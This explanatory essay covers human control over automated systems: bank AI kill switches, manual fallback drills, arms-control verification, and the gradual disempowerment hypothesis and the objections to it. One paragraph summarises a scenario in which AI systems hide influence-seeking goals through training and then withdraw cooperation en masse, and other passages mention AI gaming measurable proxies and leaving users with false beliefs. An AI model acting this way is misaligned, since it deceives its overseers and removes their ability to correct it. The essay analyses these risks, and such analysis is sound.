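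Appeals help people whose cases oversight missed. EU data protection law generally lets people demand human review of important decisions made solely by software. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the law just by having an employee sign the refusal. The ruling comes close to distinguishing formal authority from effective control. To appeal, though, the applicant still has to learn that a score decided the case.

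### Do banks have working off-switches?

Wang and Saxena repeat the claim that 72% of US banks lack off-switches or failure reporting, but the survey behind it didn't measure this. The same claim is the headline of American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*.

In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), 230 US banking professionals chose which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. About 34% picked kill-switch protocols and 38% picked notifying regulators of failures. The rest picked helping affected customers or dealing with attacks.

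These figures don't show how many banks have an off-switch. A bank with an excellent one would count towards the 34% if it was even better in the other three categories, while a bank without one wouldn't count if its reporting was worse. Several respondents may also work for the same bank. The 72% does suggest that bankers feel weakest in these two areas, because random answers would have put about 50% in any two of the four categories. The confusion may have started with the company's own press release (Wolters Kluwer (2026)), which describes the 34% of respondents as saying that the protocols "aren't in place".

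In a survey of 950 executives by the consultancy Grant Thornton (2026), bank executives were more likely than those in any other industry to say that their AI controls were untested. Nobody seems to have published a count of banks that have deliberately switched off an important AI system and kept working.

US regulators haven't filled the gap. Their revised guidance on models, published in April 2026, leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

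Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a bank must decide who can shut off an AI system, what should trigger the shutdown, what replaces the system, and who informs customers and the regulator. Corporate Compliance Insights also says someone must have the authority to shut the system off before an incident begins. Otherwise staff will spend the first hour looking for a manager while the model repeats its mistake in thousands of cases.

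Sultan Meghji, a former official at the US deposit insurer, is more worried that staff won't know when to use the switch, which was also Wiener's objection. Meghji adds that stopping a payment system halfway can itself cause a failure, so he recommends slowing the system first, then restricting it, then requiring human approval, and stopping it completely only if those steps fail. This gradual approach makes sense for a model that drifts slowly, but at Knight it would have been far better to stop everything at once.

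### Running a fallback drill

A drill shows whether people can do the urgent work without the system. Take the welfare office with 600 staff and 10,000 cases a day, which can handle 12,000 with its software and 2,000 by hand. Suppose 15% of the cases are urgent, such as claimants with no money for food. The office could run the drill like this:

1. Managers write down the pass mark before the drill, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result.
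2. They choose 60 staff at random, without warning, and give them a tenth of the cases for five days. These staff can't see the software or any of its earlier scores.
3. The 60 decide the urgent cases first. Colleagues who still have the software take the cases they can't reach.
4. Experienced examiners decide 200 of the manual cases again, without seeing the first decision.
5. Staff enter the manual decisions into the system and check that no claimant has dropped out or received two payments.

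By hand, 60 people can decide about 200 cases a day, enough for the 150 urgent ones. The other 540 staff have room for 1,800 extra cases a day, so they can take the remaining 800 and no claimant has to wait. The drill takes 300 staff days, or about 0.2% of the office's time if each person works 230 days a year.

A reasonable pass mark would require staff to decide every urgent case on the day it arrives, make no more than ten mistakes in the 200 checked cases, and lose no records. An office that gets 3% of manual decisions wrong would meet the limit on mistakes about 96% of the time, compared with about 1% for an office that gets 10% wrong. Managers should consider the software's error rate when setting the limit, since a fallback that makes more mistakes than the software may be acceptable for a week but not for a year.

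The office should also record the margin by which it passed. If the 60 staff become a fifth slower at deciding cases by hand, they will decide 160 a day and still pass, but another drop of 7% would make them fail. Recording the margin would let managers see the decline in time to schedule more practice.

A small drill can miss problems that appear only when everyone loses the system at once, such as too few phone lines or reliance on one supervisor for all the hard cases. The office should sometimes switch the software off for everybody, perhaps on a quiet day. Passing this test would show only that the office can survive an outage. To be able to remove the system permanently, the council also needs a costed hiring plan and people who can train the recruits.

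The US Navy dropped a manual skill and later brought it back. In the late 1990s, the Naval Academy stopped requiring celestial navigation, which uses the sun and stars to find a ship's position. Satellite navigation had made it look obsolete. The academy resumed teaching it in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. A sextant puts a ship within a mile or two of its true position, which is much less accurate than GPS but good enough to cross an ocean.

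The Navy's new course in celestial navigation gave students only a few hours of instruction, which was a small burden but not enough to make anyone an expert. The Navy could draw on people who still had the skill, including teachers at the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. An institution that waited until all its experts had died would have to relearn the skill from books. The Navy also kept using GPS, as a welfare office could keep its software while staff practise working without it.

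### Undoing the harm

A fallback lets an agency keep deciding new cases but doesn't help people the system has already harmed. A duty to restore would require an agency, once it discovers an error, to find everyone affected, decide their cases again and repay them without waiting for each person to appeal. Under this duty, the first tribunal ruling against income averaging in Robodebt could have started a review of every debt calculated that way.

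Requiring an agency to repay everyone would be expensive, and the expense is partly intended to give the agency a reason to test the system first. It could also discourage officials from looking for errors, so someone outside the agency should have the power to start a review.

Reversing a decision can include taking away what a company gained from it. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years. The settlement didn't undo what happened to customers whom staff had followed or accused in public.

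### The cost that rivals avoid

Safeguards can put careful institutions at a disadvantage. A trading firm whose agents stop after every false alarm will miss profitable trades that a less careful firm makes. Armies that review targets carefully face the same problem. If careful institutions lose customers or battles as a result, careless ones will set the standard and the safeguards won't protect anyone.

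Common rules can remove the disadvantage of adding safeguards by requiring them of every competitor. Before the SEC's market access rule, some brokers let fast traders send orders to exchanges without any checks, because checks slowed the orders down. The consultancy Aite estimated that this "naked access" accounted for 38% of US share trading in 2009. A single broker that insisted on checks could have lost these customers to its rivals. The rule banned the practice for all brokers, and high-speed trading continued.

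That worked because one regulator could inspect every broker and fine the ones that broke the rule. One regulator can do the same for most uses of AI by banks, employers and police within one country. Welfare offices have no rivals, so the objection hardly applies to them.

Armies have no common regulator, but they have sometimes kept common rules. The convention that failed to open treaty negotiations in November did ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, in 1995. Russia and the United States later joined the ban, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely. *Latin America's Long Game* (Anduiza, 2026) uses as its model a nuclear agreement drafted in Mexico City nearly 60 years ago. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean have joined that treaty, and none has built a nuclear weapon. Both rules were relatively easy to keep because the countries were mostly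 giving up weapons they didn't yet have. But AI targeting is already in use, and the armies that use it believe it helps them win.

The closer comparison is with nuclear treaties between the superpowers, which limited weapons that both sides already had. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors checked one that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Such agreements don't always last. The United States left that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and New START, which limited both countries' nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

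Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector. An inspector could watch a drone ask its operator for permission to fire, but the army could change that setting with a software update after the inspector left. Companies also develop AI much faster than diplomats negotiate, so a treaty could be out of date before it took effect.

Until someone solves the inspection problem, armies could start with measures that build confidence, such as telling each other how they test their systems. They could also adopt safeguards that give a rival little or no advantage, such as keeping logs and taking longer to check buildings.

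## Do many such dependences add up to a permanent loss of control?

If one welfare office can't work without its software, a court or a council can still step in. According to the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, such losses of control could spread until people have little influence over society as a whole and no way to regain it, even if no AI system rebels or malfunctions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the best-known case for it, which amounts to five premises and a conclusion:

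1. Economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well, partly because they needed people.
2. AI removes that need by doing almost everything people do, better or more cheaply.
3. Competition punishes companies and countries that hold back.
4. Votes and consumer choice are too weak to protect people on their own.
5. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.
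6. The loss of influence may therefore become permanent, and could even end in human extinction.

### How much support each premise has

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may have even more influence simply because institutions need them. A government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to run good schools, even if it doesn't care what voters think. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. So most of the economy consists of people producing things for other people.

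The best evidence comes from governments that need their citizens less. A state with large oil revenues needs less tax from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and many such states are autocracies. But Norway has been rich in oil for half a century and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy before it found oil. Political scientists also disagree about whether oil generally leads to dictatorship. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who studied countries from 1800 to 2006, found no overall tendency for it to do so. Being needed seems to help people gain influence, but they may keep it after they are no longer needed. Even the richest oil state still needs soldiers and clerks, so there is no precedent for a government that needs nobody.

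The second premise requires much more than AI can do now. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to work that the machines couldn't do. AI would have to do that new work too, with robots doing the physical part. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When AI agents tried open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected their papers. Kapoor and colleagues still expect AI to keep improving quickly, so the rejections are a poor guide to what agents will be able to do in five years.

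Competition can transfer control to AI even if every company that now keeps human review continues to do so. Suppose these companies make up 90% of an industry and grow by 3% a year, while those that drop human review grow by 8%. After about 46 years, the two groups are the same size, even though the first has grown every year. Common rules like the SEC's for brokers could prevent this within a country, so the argument is stronger for competition between countries. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to try harder to get around a rule the more it costs them, and they consider such limits mostly stopgaps.

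Consumers could lose influence over companies even while they get richer. Suppose people account for 70 units of spending in an economy of 100. The economy then grows to 2,000, and people's spending triples to 210. They can buy three times as much, but they now account for only about a tenth of spending, so companies have less reason to provide what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

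Voting is harder to dismiss, because a vote doesn't depend on having a job or an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that politicians may come to rely on AI to propose, draft and interpret laws, so winning an election would give people less power than it does now. A government with automated police would also have fewer officers who might refuse its orders. This could happen, but Kulveit and colleagues offer no evidence that elections already matter less in countries that use more AI.

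Part of the fifth premise is that some remedies cause new problems. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now rely on the state for their living, and the state no longer depends on their taxes.

Reinforcement makes a loss of influence larger, but not necessarily total. Nobody has measured how strong the effect is, but suppose that each unit of influence people lose in the economy, culture or the state makes them lose another 0.3 units in each of the other two. Each round of losses is then 60% of the one before, and an initial loss of one unit grows to 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 units. At 0.5 units instead of 0.3, every round would be as large as the last, and the losses would continue until people had no influence left.

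Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to sway politicians and public opinion. The industry eventually lost much of that fight, and smoking among American adults fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022, after medical research, lawsuits, taxes and limits on advertising. So the economy, culture and the state can also correct one another, though here it took decades and many people died in the meantime.

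The evidence is weakest for the claim that the loss of control would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it, and they allow that people might stay alive and prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues note that even the worst regimes in history relied on people and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. An automated regime might not rely on people in this way, which is a good reason to think recovery would be harder but doesn't establish that it would be impossible.

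*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that spend their resources on visible crises and let people become less able to question AI. The simulated institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. But Sahoo built the point of no return into the model, so the simulation can't show that real institutions have one.

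### Three related arguments

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar slow loss six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He begins with the difference between what people want and what they can measure. A police force, for example, can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. Because AI is very good at finding whatever improves the measured result, it will increasingly find ways to do so without achieving what people want. For a while, people notice and choose better measures, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without more AI, which also needs something to measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and countries that slow down fall behind.

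Christiano adds a second danger, that some AI systems might come to seek influence for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on this. Such systems would perform well in training because that is a good way to gain influence, so good results wouldn't reveal them. They would cooperate until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once, and then stop, perhaps during a war or a cyberattack. Leaders might then find that their orders weren't carried out. A reliable test for hidden goals would remove most of this danger, but it wouldn't help people whose government no longer needed them.

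In the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2024 accumulative hypothesis, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, many smaller AI-related harms weaken political and economic structures. Eventually, a triggering event that a healthier society would have survived makes those structures collapse permanently. In Kulveit and colleagues' version, nothing has to collapse, and the economy may thrive throughout. Practised manual fallbacks are therefore a better defence against Kasirzadeh's scenario than against theirs.

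In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make a loss of control last by keeping a regime's goals the same for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions drift because leaders die and their successors reinterpret the rules. AI wouldn't age, and computers can correct errors in stored data. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a text, and each letter has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in each copy before the next check. If the computer restores each letter by majority vote, an error can get through only when the same letter changes in at least two copies. The chance of that is about three in a trillion for each letter.

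Such a regime would also have to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself. They argue that this would be technologically possible, but don't claim that it is likely. The institution could preserve good or bad goals.

Lock-in does not fill the gap in the case for permanence, because it is nearly the opposite of gradual disempowerment. Lock-in requires somebody to choose the goals and become strong enough to stop all competition, whereas in gradual disempowerment nobody chooses the outcome and competition never stops. Gradual disempowerment could still lead to lock-in if one government or company eventually defeated the rest, but that additional step would need its own evidence.

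### Slow adoption and institutions that adapt

Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI could transform society, but they expect the pace to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a technology can be as transformative as electricity and still be normal. Some evidence points to slow adoption. Only 2% of UK financial firms in October's survey used AI agents with broad autonomy, and the Pentagon took seven months to replace one company's models.

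Kapoor and colleagues value institutions as a source of stability, but they say institutions need serious reform and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. The objection therefore doesn't depend on institutions looking after themselves.

The best reply is that the hypothesis already describes a gradual process, so slow adoption would delay the loss of control without changing the trend toward it. Some of what slows AI adoption is the need to get people's agreement. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out whether drug testing could be faster, for instance by using computer simulations. Faster testing could save many lives, but it could also give doctors and volunteers fewer chances to refuse.

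How much a slow transition helps depends on what people do with the time. The 46 years in the example of the two groups of companies would include about a dozen US presidential elections, while a five-year transition might include only one. The objection is therefore strong against forecasts of an imminent loss of control, but weaker against the claim that one could eventually happen.

In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities, would probably not replace human officials completely. If they are right, governments will still need some officials, though perhaps too few to give ordinary citizens much influence.

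### Electricity and markets

On one view, AI would be one more thing that limits what a government can do without ending self-government. Modern cities couldn't survive for long without electricity, but their residents still elect mayors. Countries depend just as heavily on markets that nobody controls. In September 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold government bonds, and within a month the government had dropped most of the cuts and Prime Minister Liz Truss had announced her resignation. Parliament still had the legal right to cut taxes, but the markets had made unfunded cuts very expensive. Voters were still able to remove the governing party, and they did so at the next election.

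Kulveit and colleagues would answer that earlier technologies still needed people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to decide what to calculate. Markets put pressure on governments too, but many of the buyers, sellers and savers are people, so prices partly reflect what people want. If AI-run companies did most of the buying and selling, the pressure on governments could be just as strong but reflect people's wishes much less.

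The objection defeats one simple version of the argument, that depending on a technology is enough to lose control to it. The case for gradual disempowerment has to rest on AI replacing people. Most AI systems in use today are closer to electricity than to replacements for people, because the banks, armies and offices that depend on them still need staff.

### AI that works for ordinary people

AI could also give people more influence. Someone who received a Robodebt notice could have asked an assistant to find the averaging mistake and write an appeal. Citizens could have an AI read every bill before their legislature and alert them to the clauses that affect them. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists such help among the reasons to think the problem may solve itself, arguing that if people avoid AI's other dangers, advanced AI will help them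 with this one. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose AI delegates that argue for a person's interests and can keep up with other AI systems.

However, an aligned AI may be doing what a company or a ministry wants. Suppose residents use their assistants to write 200 objections to a new building, and the developer uses its own to write 5,000 letters of support. The council can't read them all, so an official asks another AI for a summary. Every system has done what its user asked, but the residents may have less influence than when they wrote 50 letters by hand and the official read them. People may also misjudge whether an assistant is serving them. Users of Claude, for example, gave above-average ratings to some conversations that seemed to have left them with false beliefs.

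The effect depends on how equal people's access to AI is and on whether officials respond to what it produces, so neither side can settle the question by argument. A government could influence both, for instance by giving every claimant a good AI assistant and requiring officials to answer appeals.

### Why people might not use a right they still have

AI systems have no legal right to vote, shareholders own the companies that run them, and legislatures can ban the systems. As long as this remains true, people can in principle change course.

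The reply is that people can keep the right to overrule an AI even as exercising that right becomes more damaging to them. 80,000 Hours describes a company board that goes against its AI's advice and sees the share price plummet because the AI had a far better strategy. Directors remain free to reject the AI's advice, but those who want to keep their jobs will learn to follow it.

The pressure can be stronger when the harm falls on everyone. Suppose ten countries use a system that slowly weakens people's influence everywhere. Each country that stops using it loses 10 units of income, but gives every country, including itself, a benefit worth 3 units. Whatever the others do, a country that stops is 7 units worse off than if it had continued. Yet if all ten stop, each gains 30 units and loses 10, so each is 20 units better off. All ten could therefore keep the legal power to stop and want everyone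 to stop, but never do so. An enforceable agreement that penalized each country more than 7 units for continuing would solve the problem.

In the same example, if the system became so harmful that stopping it brought each country more than 10 units, a country would stop even on its own. If the benefit were between 1 and 10 units, all ten would gain by stopping together, but none would stop alone. Legal control therefore protects well against severe and obvious harm, but much less against moderate harm that many countries share.

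Owners and voters also need to know when to act. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Christiano imagines investors who own very profitable companies but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they are changing the world.

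Ownership may not last as a source of power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and well connected but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports the claim that owners can lose control, but the aristocracy lost it to other people, and many more English people could vote at the end of that process than at the beginning.

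### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, leaders of the main AI companies began to argue in public about whether people should hand decisions over to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture on the question at Harvard in October. He said the industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of companies and governments, and that people in the industry saw this as inevitable, though not necessarily good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball disagreed that it was inevitable, and in November he published a version of the lecture (Ball, *The Silent Consensus*, 2026) as his personal view, not necessarily OpenAI's.

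An employee of a large AI lab described that resignation to the writer Ruxandra Teslo. According to Teslo's account in *Handing over humanity* (2026), the employee saw no alternative to permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. This wasn't the employee's preferred outcome, but the employee considered it much better than everyone dying.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported a more positive view in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, some employees agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical. They give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that if statistics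 show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, or not at all.

According to the article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, and that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. He also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

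Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposed letting AI govern, but thought it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei. Castro notes that Axios told Newsweek it stood by its report.

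Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company that kept to such a limit would have to hold back a product, so the proposal is more than a slogan. But the same statement praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Competition can do both and still put any company that holds back at a disadvantage.

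The leaders all say publicly that they want people to stay in charge, while all their companies sell AI that does more and more of people's work. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful for a single car, but less useful for many tasks together. If an AI drafts a law, estimates its effects, sorts the public's comments and answers legislators' questions, it has completed four tasks. Nobody has handed the government over to it, but the legislators may have little left to decide.

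There is still a good case for delegating some decisions to AI when people agree on the goal, can measure the results and can take back control. With self-driving cars, people agree that the cars should arrive without hitting anyone, they can count the crashes, and a city could allow human drivers back if the cars got worse. These conditions are much harder to meet when the decision is about what society should aim for. In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. People disagree about what deserves a reward, so they would have no agreed measure, comparable to a crash rate, for judging the AI's decisions.

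80,000 Hours accepts that some futures in which AI is in charge could be very good, and that humanity might one day choose one. It mainly worries that people could end up in such a future without meaning to, and that few of them would endorse it. Someone could therefore welcome self-driving cars, and even be open to government by AI eventually, and still want to prevent gradual disempowerment.

### Evidence that would favour each side

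Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking people's influence directly, including the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. Several developments would help to decide between their argument and the objections:

| What to watch | Would support the hypothesis | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Income from work | A long fall in its share of GDP, with no new kinds of work for people | A stable share even after AI can do most jobs |
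| Governments that live on AI profits | They weaken elections or neglect citizens | They stay as responsive as before |
| Company boards that overrule AI | Investors and customers leave | The companies do about as well as their rivals |
| Costly restrictions on AI | Countries drop them when rivals pull ahead | Countries keep them, or rivals adopt them too |
| Decisions returned to people | Few institutions try, and most give up | Many succeed and still do the work well |

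Rising wages and general prosperity would be weak evidence that people are keeping control. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse before it has taken over all of them. Wages could therefore rise for years whether or not control is being permanently lost. Christiano expects people to get richer for a while as they lose control, and he counts looking prosperous among the easily measured goals that AI would pursue.

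The last two rows of the table could provide evidence much sooner. Countries and institutions are already restricting some uses of AI, and researchers can check after a few years which restrictions lasted and what disadvantages they caused. A school district that keeps its ban after neighbouring districts drop theirs would be weak evidence against the hypothesis. An army or a large bank that gave up a system its rivals kept, and didn't fall behind them, would be much stronger evidence.
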